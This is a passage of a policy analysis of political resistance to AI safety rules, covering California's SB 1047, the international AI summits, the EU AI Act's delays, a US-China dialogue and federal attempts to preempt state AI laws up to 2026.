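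The first of these objections suggests regulating more models, while the second suggests regulating fewer uses. Supporters replied to both that the most dangerous abilities would probably appear first in the largest models, whatever their makers intended them for. The AI Now Institute attributes the veto to "immense pressure". Newsom was under pressure, but his message is also consistent with his thinking the bill was badly designed. He appointed a group of experts to advise on a replacement, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower law based mainly on disclosure.

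The fight over SB 1047 weakens the idea that equity provisions turn people against safety rules. The bill had no such provisions, yet it drew heavier organised opposition than Biden's order had, including from leading Democrats. James Q. Wilson's account of concentrated costs predicts this better than party identity does. Opinion on the bill did not divide clearly along party lines, at least while the legislature was considering it.

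AI safety later came to be seen partly as a Democratic cause. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, notes that one search can reveal which side an expert took on SB 1047, and that this is enough to discredit many safety advocates with a hostile audience. He argues that the cause had become "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation" without becoming something that Democrats would fight for. The party's 2024 platform did call for regulation to catch up with innovation, according to GZERO Media, but Harris spoke of beating China in AI in her convention speech. Leicht also found little Democratic protest when Vice President JD Vance disparaged AI safety in a speech in Paris in February 2025.

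### Accelerationists and effective altruists

Some opponents objected to slowing AI down at all. Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began on social media in 2022. Its followers hold that technological progress driven by free markets is the main source of human welfare, and that delaying it causes deaths. The name parodies effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Some effective altruists rank an AI catastrophe among the world's most serious problems, and donors connected with the movement paid for much of the early research and advocacy on AI safety.

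Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the best-known statement of accelerationist ideas, two weeks before Biden signed his order. The manifesto listed "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "sustainability" among the slogans of technology's enemies. So opponents of regulation were also grouping catastrophic risk with social causes before the order.

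E/acc consisted mostly of jokes and online arguments, and its direct influence on legislation is doubtful. Investors who shared its outlook could offer politicians money. In December 2023 Andreessen's partner, Ben Horowitz, criticised attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D" (the order set its threshold in FLOPs, or computing operations) and, TIME reports, promised that the firm would support like-minded candidates and oppose others. In June 2024 Trump said that the "tech guys" in California had given him $12 million. A month later he chose Vance as his running mate. Fortune (2024) traced Vance's views on AI partly to his ties with Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit regulation. The money can't explain the original pledge, which Trump had made in Iowa six months before he described the donation, but it may have helped to keep innovation at the centre of the Republican argument.

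Attacking effective altruism gave opponents of AI safety regulation a group to blame. The movement was already in trouble. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its largest donors, was convicted of fraud in November 2023 after his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Later that month OpenAI's board, two of whose members had ties to the movement, briefly dismissed Altman. Critics of SB 1047 described the bill as the work of a small, wealthy network whose fears were closer to science fiction than to science. They treated people concerned about AI risk as a sect because it was easier to turn the public against a sect than against the bill's reporting requirements.

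From the left, the AI Now Institute argues that the interest of philanthropists and governments in existential risk drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, and brought officials closer to the industry they were supposed to oversee. The institute accused the AI safety movement of serving AI companies, while accelerationists accused it of stifling them. Both charges could be partly true of different people, but they can't both describe SB 1047, which most of the large developers tried to defeat.

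Defenders replied that who funds an argument doesn't show whether it is right, and that the bill's opponents had far more money at stake. They could also point to supporters outside effective altruism, such as the actors' union. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety was linked to one of the bill's sponsors, told TIME that safety was a bipartisan issue. These replies address the claim that the bill belonged to one sect, but not the accurate complaint that a few donors had paid for a large share of the advocacy. Leicht, who is sympathetic to the cause, thinks the movement's early decision to address elites rather than the general public left it without voters to call on when elites changed their minds.

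By April 2025 the attacks had reached Congress, where Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, announced an investigation into whether an AI nonprofit had misused public money. The AI Now Institute, which was not an ally of the AI safety movement, saw this as political targeting of groups that wanted laws like SB 1047.

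## Resistance to international AI rules, 2020 to 2026

Most of the international texts on AI that governments have refused to support were non-binding. Poland withheld support from a European statement in 2020 because of two words in it, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a summit declaration in Paris in 2025. Over the same period, the European Union passed a binding law, the AI Act, and then postponed much of it.

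Opponents of international AI rules have used arguments about sovereignty, cost and identity, often in the same speech. Sovereignty arguments are about who makes the rule, so they should no longer apply if the country chooses to adopt the same rule itself. Cost arguments should weaken if compliance becomes cheap. Identity arguments are about what the rule implies for a group's values or standing, so a change of wording may resolve them but a longer deadline will not.

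### Poland and two words in an EU text

In autumn 2020 the EU's member states were close to agreeing on Council conclusions about AI and fundamental rights. Council conclusions are statements that have no legal force and that governments normally adopt by consensus. According to the Council of the European Union's *Presidency conclusions* (2020), one government kept objecting to the term "gender equality", arguing that neither the EU treaties nor the Charter of Fundamental Rights uses the word "gender".

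That government was Poland's, then led by the conservative Law and Justice party. It said it had nothing against equality but found "gender" poorly defined in EU law, according to Research Professional News' *Ambassador says government supports equality but ‘gender’ is poorly defined*. Agence Europe's *Adoption of EU Council Presidency conclusions on Charter of Fundamental Rights* reported that Poland asked for different wording. Other governments refused, partly because the phrase was already in two other Council texts from that summer.

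Germany, which held the Council's rotating presidency, gave up on consensus and issued the draft as "presidency conclusions", which express only the presidency's position. Germany noted that 26 delegations supported the text or did not object to it. Poland had stopped the statement from becoming a common position of all 27 governments, but the phrase "gender equality" stayed in.

The text also supported requirements on the documentation, testing and accountability of AI systems, and the presidency reported that all delegations agreed on its core elements. Poland's objection held up these passages too, because a government must accept or reject a consensus text as a whole.

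*Engines of Patriarchy* (Schopmans and Cupać, 2021) treated the episode as an early sign of a larger conflict. It linked the episode to the coalition against women's rights at the UN, whose members had already threatened to block whole texts over single phrases. A government that ranks the traditional family above most other goals may accept losing an agreement on AI to protect it. Schopmans and Cupać expected such governments to threaten to veto entire AI laws, and to resist more as gender equality became more prominent in them. They acknowledged that negotiations could also collapse because supporters of the gender equality language insisted on keeping it.

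The largest test so far went against that prediction. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, mentions gender equality, and no government stopped it. One reason is that the EU passed the act under its internal market powers, which require a qualified majority of governments instead of unanimity, so no single government could veto it.

Poland's government had also changed, in December 2023, and the 2020 objection had reflected the position of the previous governing party more than that of the country. In April 2025 Poland hosted a meeting of equality ministers in Warsaw, whose topics included how AI reproduces sexist stereotypes (Agence Europe's *Combating sexist stereotypes in digital age and discrimination against Roma*). Polskie Radio (2025) reported that the Polish minister, Katarzyna Kotula, named AI first among three priorities. That June, while Poland still held the presidency, ministers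 approved the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on Advancing Gender Equality in the AI-Driven Digital Age* (2025).

Other governments have since raised the same objection. In November 2025 Bulgaria abstained on a joint EU position about a Council of Europe recommendation on equality and AI, and Hungary opposed it. In its statement in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), Bulgaria cited rulings by its constitutional court that "sex" has only a biological meaning. Hungary argued in the same document, among other things, that the decision should rest on the treaty article about discrimination rather than the internal market article behind the AI Act. The Council normally needs unanimity under the discrimination article, so this change would have given Hungary a veto.

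Hungary also described equality as a "purely incidental" aim of the AI Act, so even a determined opponent of gender language was willing to separate that language from the rest of AI law. Identity language seriously endangers a technical rule only when both are in the same text and one government can block that text.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

A series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The first was a closed event about AI risks, while the fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, drew about 300,000 people and was "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

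| Summit | Safety in the agreed text | Endorsed by | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A warning of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A ministers' statement on setting thresholds for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons | 27 countries and the EU | China, which attended |
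| Paris, February 2025 | "Safety" as one item in a list that also included gender equality and sustainable development | 60 countries, including China, the EU and the African Union | The US and the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A call for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, without the word "safety" | 90 countries, including the US, China and Russia, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None among the major AI powers |

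In Seoul, 16 companies also promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. One was Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, although China had not signed the ministers' statement.

The UK and the US both refused to sign the Paris declaration, but for opposite reasons, according to the Law Gazette. The British government found it too weak. A minister, Twycross (2025), later wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security.

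Some observers doubted this explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025) mentions reports that the US had questioned the wording, reportedly including "sustainable and inclusive AI". Downing Street denied that the British decision had anything to do with the US. The UK had signed other agreements in Paris, including one on sustainability, so the word "sustainable" alone can't have been the obstacle.

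The US gave no official reason for refusing. The closest thing to an explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit.

### Three arguments in one speech

Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that the administration would avoid excessive regulation, that AI would stay free of ideological bias, and that it would create jobs for American workers. He also used all three kinds of argument against foreign rules.

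Vance argued on sovereignty grounds that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, as some were reportedly considering. On cost, he complained that small firms paid endless legal bills to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that some had blocked European users to avoid it. He added that restricting AI would protect incumbents from competition. His identity argument was about censorship and criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. He said protecting children from predators was different from stopping adults from reading opinions that a government considers misinformation.

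The GDPR and the Digital Services Act don't require anyone to test a frontier model, so Vance's speech is better evidence of hostility to European digital regulation in general than of any objection to safety duties. Its most often quoted line is that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times (2025)). Vance also acknowledged that a focus on opportunity did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window", a caveat that Hodges (2025) quoted while praising him in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

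Vance left before President Emmanuel Macron's closing address. Macron agreed that Europe should cut red tape, but argued for regulation to make AI trustworthy, DW reported. A compromise over costs was therefore conceivable, but it would not have addressed the complaint about censorship. In Washington, the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed Vance's speech as a rejection of "European-style, risk-averse, speech-limiting" regulation, a phrase that combines the arguments about cost and speech much as Vance had.

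A year later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, developed the same themes in New Delhi. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) "totally" rejects global governance of AI on behalf of the US and says that governance has to be local. Kratsios also attacked "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" as excuses for bureaucracy. Safety testing doesn't necessarily involve climate or equity. By grouping them, Kratsios tied rules about dangerous models to older American party disputes, as Marc Andreessen's manifesto had done in 2023.

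Kratsios also used his defence of sovereignty to promote American technology. He urged governments to build "sovereign" AI with American chips and models, and announced loans, a programme to include local companies and a volunteer corps to help install the systems. A country may reasonably want these things, but if sovereignty means freedom from foreign control, a data centre that runs on imported technology raises at least as serious a question about it as an international testing standard does. Kratsios answered that American firms would build the infrastructure and the partner country would own it.

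### Why the US signed in New Delhi

The US nevertheless endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), and the signatories promise to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". They recognise the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures". Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

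A draft dated 10 February, which officials circulated in Brussels as the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), was almost identical to the final text. Negotiators had settled the soft language at least nine days before the declaration's formal date, so Kratsios's speech did not produce it, though American views may have influenced earlier drafts.

Brookings suggests that the US may accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies. That is consistent with the US signing in New Delhi but doesn't explain why it refused to sign in Paris, since the Paris statement wasn't binding either. In the Paris passages that Computer Weekly quoted, signatories called for talks on AI governance and raised safety, gender equality and sustainable development. The New Delhi text has none of those terms, so it is impossible to tell from the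 American signature alone which of them had mattered.

Some safety work continued alongside the declaration, even as officials dropped the vocabulary of safety. Leading AI companies endorsed a separate set of voluntary commitments (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio presented an international scientific report that covers model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the renamed American testing centre, CAISI, still convened a network of government safety institutes, according to Brookings.

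### The EU AI Act at home and abroad

The AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer has to comply or give up its European customers, and it may follow the European rules everywhere to avoid running two versions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this influence the "Brussels effect". Other countries can copy the EU by choice. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that, like the AI Act, sorts uses of AI by risk.

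Only part of the act is about severe harm from the most capable models. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. A much larger part of the act governs "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for loans, and affects many ordinary businesses.

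American pressure increased as the start date for the rules on AI models approached. In the spring of 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission to oppose a draft code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance for developers. Meta refused to sign the finished code in July, citing legal uncertainty, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. Like Vance, he was objecting to digital rules in general.

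European companies also objected to the EU's AI Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping. Officials had also not finished the technical standards that companies needed to meet the act's high-risk duties. These objections did not depend on seeing the EU as a foreign power or the act as an insult.

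The EU granted much of the request. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates in the Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026:

- Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months that took effect six days before the original deadline.
- Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.
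- New bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026.

American officials may have contributed to the delay, but the choice of duties suggests that European firms mattered more. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which burden Europe's banks, manufacturers and employers. The duties on frontier models, which fall mainly on American developers, were already in force. A concession made chiefly to Washington would probably have eased those duties first. The bans on imagery are also hard to reconcile with a general retreat from regulation. Industry seems to have partly won a dispute over costs, although the Commission may also have hoped that the Omnibus would calm the Americans.

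### Rules made elsewhere

Lower-income countries would seem the most likely to resist safety rules as an outside imposition, because almost none of them has a frontier developer and most of the proposals come from richer countries. Kratsios appealed to this concern in New Delhi when he said that a focus on safety "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". The Heritage Foundation, also from Washington, had made a similar argument about family planning in Nairobi in 2019.

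Open resistance by these governments is hard to find. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia all endorsed the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm, and the African Union endorsed the Paris statement. Nigeria and South Africa are not on the New Delhi list, but that doesn't mean they refused, because governments were still joining after the summit. Khaleej Times counted 86 countries on 21 February, and the ministry's list has 90.

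Many lower-income governments gave safety a lower priority. According to Brookings, the summits shifted from safety to adoption because much of the world wanted to share in AI and feared being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that don't suit local needs. The New Delhi signatories accordingly wrote at length about affordable access, skills and open-source applications. A government that thinks its citizens may never get a useful AI system in their own language has a fair reason to put access first, and can do so without opposing testing.

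These governments also have little reason to organise against a duty to test frontier models, which falls on a few companies elsewhere. A rule that restricted their access to technology would give them more reason. The clearest example was the Biden administration's "diffusion framework" of January 2025, which limited exports of advanced chips on security grounds. Kratsios reminded his Indian hosts that it had placed their country in a "supposed second tier", and that Trump had repealed it. On the sidelines of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains, so access to technology also served as a diplomatic inducement.

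If international safety rules came to depend on controls over chips or model weights, lower-income countries might well start to resist them. They would object on grounds of both sovereignty and cost, and their objections would have a stronger basis than objections to a testing standard.

### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US and China, the two governments most likely to distrust each other's proposals on AI, agreed to hold talks about it. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports the American announcement of 25 September, which included a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November.

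The two governments used different names for the talks. In the American account, both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence". Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, which falls short of adopting it, and the Chinese statement of 26 September referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The difference could matter later because "super intelligence" suggests talks about the most powerful future systems, while "AI" leaves room for chips, trade and military uses.

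Poland's partners had needed to agree on one text, so a disagreement over two words prevented consensus. The United States and China could each publish their own version and continue their dialogue. This arrangement also suits the American position on sovereignty, because Kratsios had rejected global governance while praising "bilateral diplomacy". Neither government has accepted a duty to test models or report incidents through the dialogue, and a proposal from either for such a duty would be a much harder test of their willingness to cooperate.

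### The cases against the conditions

Research on earlier norms suggested five conditions that favour backlash: the norm touches a group's identity, its sponsor looks like a rival or outsider, it is introduced through pressure and has few local advocates, leaders gain by resisting it, and opponents already have a network.

| Case | Identity | Rival or outsider | Pressure, few advocates | Leaders gain | Existing network | Result |
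|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 2020 | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear | Yes | No consensus, but the wording survived |
| US refusal in Paris, 2025 | Partly | Partly | No | Unclear | Yes | Others adopted the statement |
| UK refusal in Paris, 2025 | No | No | No | No sign | No sign | Others adopted the statement |
| US opposition to EU rules | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Duties on frontier models took effect |
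| European industry and the AI Act | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes | High-risk duties postponed |
| Lower-income countries | No | Partly | Partly | No sign | No sign | No organised resistance; safety lost priority |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | No | Yes | No | Unclear | No sign | Talks agreed under two names |

The conditions describe Poland's objection fairly well, yet Poland achieved little. European industry clearly met only one of the conditions but won the largest change to a binding law. James Q. Wilson's contrast between concentrated and dispersed costs explains industry's success better, though imperfectly, because the high-risk duties fell on a great many firms. The British refusal fits neither account if the government was sincere in saying it wanted more on security.

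The US and China agreed to talk despite their rivalry, perhaps because the agreement required so little of either. The evidence is weakest on whether leaders gain by resisting international rules. Think tanks praised Vance, but they already agreed with him, and their praise helps a politician less than votes or donations would.

The five conditions also leave out the voting rule. In 2020, one government could block a common EU statement because the Council was seeking consensus, whereas the AI Act needed only a qualified majority. If an international safety agreement required unanimity, any government with an identity complaint could block it, however few people shared the complaint.

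## The attempt to override US state AI laws, May 2025 to March 2026

President Trump's repeal of the Biden order left the states as the main source of binding AI rules in the United States. Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from enforcing those rules, first through a budget bill and then a defence bill, and failed both times. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, and his staff pressed a Republican legislator in Utah to drop a safety bill. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development.

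### The state laws at stake

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the main state laws on frontier safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It requires developers to disclose their risk assessments and what they are doing to reduce the risks, according to PYMNTS, and takes effect in January 2027.

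Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care that their software did not discriminate unlawfully against consumers. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act, but Colorado replaced it before any court had ruled. The new law, signed on 14 May 2026, relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

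Neither of the two frontier safety laws existed when the Senate voted in July 2025 on the first attempt at preemption. The laws then at risk mostly concerned deepfakes, privacy, discrimination and state governments' own use of AI.

### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

The budget bill that the House of Representatives passed on 22 May 2025 contained a ten-year moratorium, which would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing any law aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States could still have passed such laws, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, doubted that they would bother if they couldn't enforce them (Cantwell, 2025, *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*).

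*Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explains the moratorium's main exceptions. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any comparable technology. A state could have sued any lender for discrimination, including one that used AI, but it could not have required audits only of lenders that used AI. A duty to test frontier models would have been unenforceable because it applies only to AI.

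Republicans chose a budget bill because of the Senate's voting rules. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a vote by refusing to end debate. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but under the "Byrd rule" each provision must have a more than incidental effect on the budget. A ban on state laws doesn't obviously save or spend federal money, so its supporters pointed to $500 million for AI in the same part of the bill and argued that a single national market would increase tax revenue.

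In the Senate, Ted Cruz linked the ban to BEAD, a federal programme of broadband grants. He made the link more explicit after the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, raised concerns. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) argues that the revised text probably put the whole $42.5 billion programme at risk, not just the new $500 million. The change was meant to satisfy the parliamentarian, but it gave senators another reason to object, because a rural state might have had to choose between its deepfake law and its broadband funding.

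### How the vote reached 99 to 1

Opposition grew mainly after the House vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, said she hadn't known about the moratorium when she voted for the bill. In the Senate, the Republicans Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Axios (2025) reported that Republican critics valued their own states' AI laws and disliked the threat to broadband grants.

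Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted certain laws. The former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and others then contacted her office in outrage, and she abandoned the deal. In a statement published by MeriTalk, she said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She, Cantwell and two other senators proposed removing the provision, and early on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

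Far fewer senators opposed the provision than the margin suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could remove it if every Democrat voted the same way, and at least five had turned against it. Once the provision was certain to fail, the other Republicans had little reason to vote for a ban that many Republican governors opposed. Alvarez, who also opposed the ban, attributes its failure to bad drafting and the budget rules, and denies that almost all senators objected to overriding state laws.

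Republican leaders also had few votes to spare on the budget bill itself. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Tillis and Paul already planned to vote against it, which left room for only one more defection. Few senators would have risked the president's main legislation for a clause about AI.

Cruz instead blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader, and "transgender groups" and left-wing groups that he said wanted to mandate "woke AI". Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* notes that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who opposed the ban.

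### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, proposed putting a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Trump supported the idea in a post, complaining of "Woke AI" and warning that China would catch up (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time the sponsors needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from Democrats. Brian Schatz, a Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the proposal a "poison pill". It failed after resistance from both parties (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

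On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), relied on courts, grants and existing federal statutes:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws, for example as unconstitutional restrictions on trade between states.
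- The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States with a listed law would lose access to BEAD money not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
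- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

The disclosure standard posed the most direct threat to laws like SB 53, which mainly require disclosure. But the order did not mention catastrophic risk, and the only state law it criticised for its content was Colorado's, on the ground that the law might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

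The order's child safety exemption applied only to the draft legislation that Trump's advisers had to prepare, as did similar exemptions for data centres and states' own use of AI. The exemption did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, although news reports often described child safety as exempt from the order.

The order could put pressure on states even if the federal government never won in court, since a lawsuit is expensive and the loss of a grant is immediate. Colorado is a doubtful example of this, because its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had supported a moratorium before anyone sued and so had his own reasons to replace the law.

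### A Republican safety bill in Utah

In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House who had worked for Google, introduced a bill much like the laws in California and New York. HB 286 covered developers that trained models using more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments, and report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Better Utah, a group that tracks state legislation, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones. The bill also required child protection plans for widely used chatbots.

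Fiefia told reporters that the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had inspired the bill. Raine's family is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. A House committee approved the bill by eight votes to none on 27 January.

In a one-sentence memo dated 12 February, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House declared itself "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill" that went against the administration's AI agenda. The House had already put the bill on hold on 5 February, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), though many reports credited the memo with stopping it. Private pressure may have come first, as Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a critical commentary, reported that officials had urged Fiefia for weeks to drop the bill and told him no amendment would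 satisfy them. The bill died in the House in early March without a vote.

The White House never publicly explained its objection to the bill. The bill's Senate sponsor mentioned national security concerns but wouldn't elaborate. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that had strongly supported Trump, found this hard to believe. He noted that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had pushed for looser controls on selling advanced chips to China.

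KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported a speech in which Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, defended the states. He distinguished developing a model to compete with China from selling "sexualized chatbots to kids", and said he would intervene in the second case. He strongly defended child protection, but gave little support to the parts of HB 286 about weapons and cyberattacks.

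On 3 March more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Defying the White House didn't end his career, though one primary isn't enough evidence that voters rewarded him for the bill.

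News From The States reported that a separate Utah bill on companion chatbots kept advancing while HB 286 was on hold. Something similar happened in Nebraska and Tennessee, where Republican senators had introduced transparency bills modelled on those in California and New York. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the sponsors of both bills narrowed them to chatbots after White House officials contacted legislators. Ken Yager, the Tennessee sponsor, told a committee that a phone call that morning had led to the changes, and that the bill no longer regulated a company just for being a frontier developer.

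### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March the White House published its recommendations to Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the recommendations create no legal duties by themselves. The framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which it calls an inherently interstate matter with implications for foreign policy and national security. It would also bar them from penalising developers when someone else uses a model to break the law. States would keep their general laws, including those on fraud and child protection. They would also keep control over zoning and their own use of AI.

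Under the framework, Congress would replace the state safety laws with very little. It proposes that national security agencies should have enough expertise to understand frontier models and should consult developers about them. It would not require developers to test models, report incidents or accept audits, and it opposes a new federal regulator. Some members of Congress wanted more. Blackburn's own bill was much stricter, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act later combined preemption with federal duties.

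### The case for a single national rule

A frontier developer normally releases the same model across the country, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rules for everyone. If that state is California, voters in Ohio have no say in who makes them. Bullock, who studies AI law and opposed the moratorium, agrees in *AI Federalism* (2025) that the federal government should ideally lead on frontier development. He also accepts that premature rules can lock a technology into a bad path.

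Frazier and Thierer give examples of Congress removing state rules without writing new federal ones. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating fares and routes, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. Under the moratorium, companies would still have had to obey general laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products. Frazier and Thierer worried that a large developer could manage different audits and reports in New York and Illinois, but that these would add up for a small one. In January 2026 a coalition that included the R Street Institute made a more modest request, for temporary and targeted preemption of certain state laws (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, 2026).

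The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion by 2035.

The smaller part of this estimate, $39 billion, comes from cheaper contractors. CCIA guesses that uniform rules would increase the use of AI in professional services by 20%. It puts the productivity gain from AI at 15%, so contractors would become 3% more productive, which would save $39 billion on $1.3 trillion of contracts.

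The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA takes a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035, and assumes the government will collect 17.3% of the gain. It then credits the entire gain to preemption, as if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force, which contradicts the first part of the estimate. If preemption increased adoption by 20% everywhere and output rose in proportion, preemption would account for a sixth of the gain, or about $94 billion in revenue. That figure still depends on the 20% increase, for which CCIA gives no evidence.

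CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the benefit at up to $269 billion six months earlier. The estimate more than doubled because CCIA changed its growth assumptions, although the estimated saving on contractors fell from $65 billion to $39 billion.

Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output because of its law. Nobody can compare the projection with actual results, because Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. Although these numbers are weak, the argument about a patchwork of state laws concerns real costs, which nobody has measured well.

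### The case against

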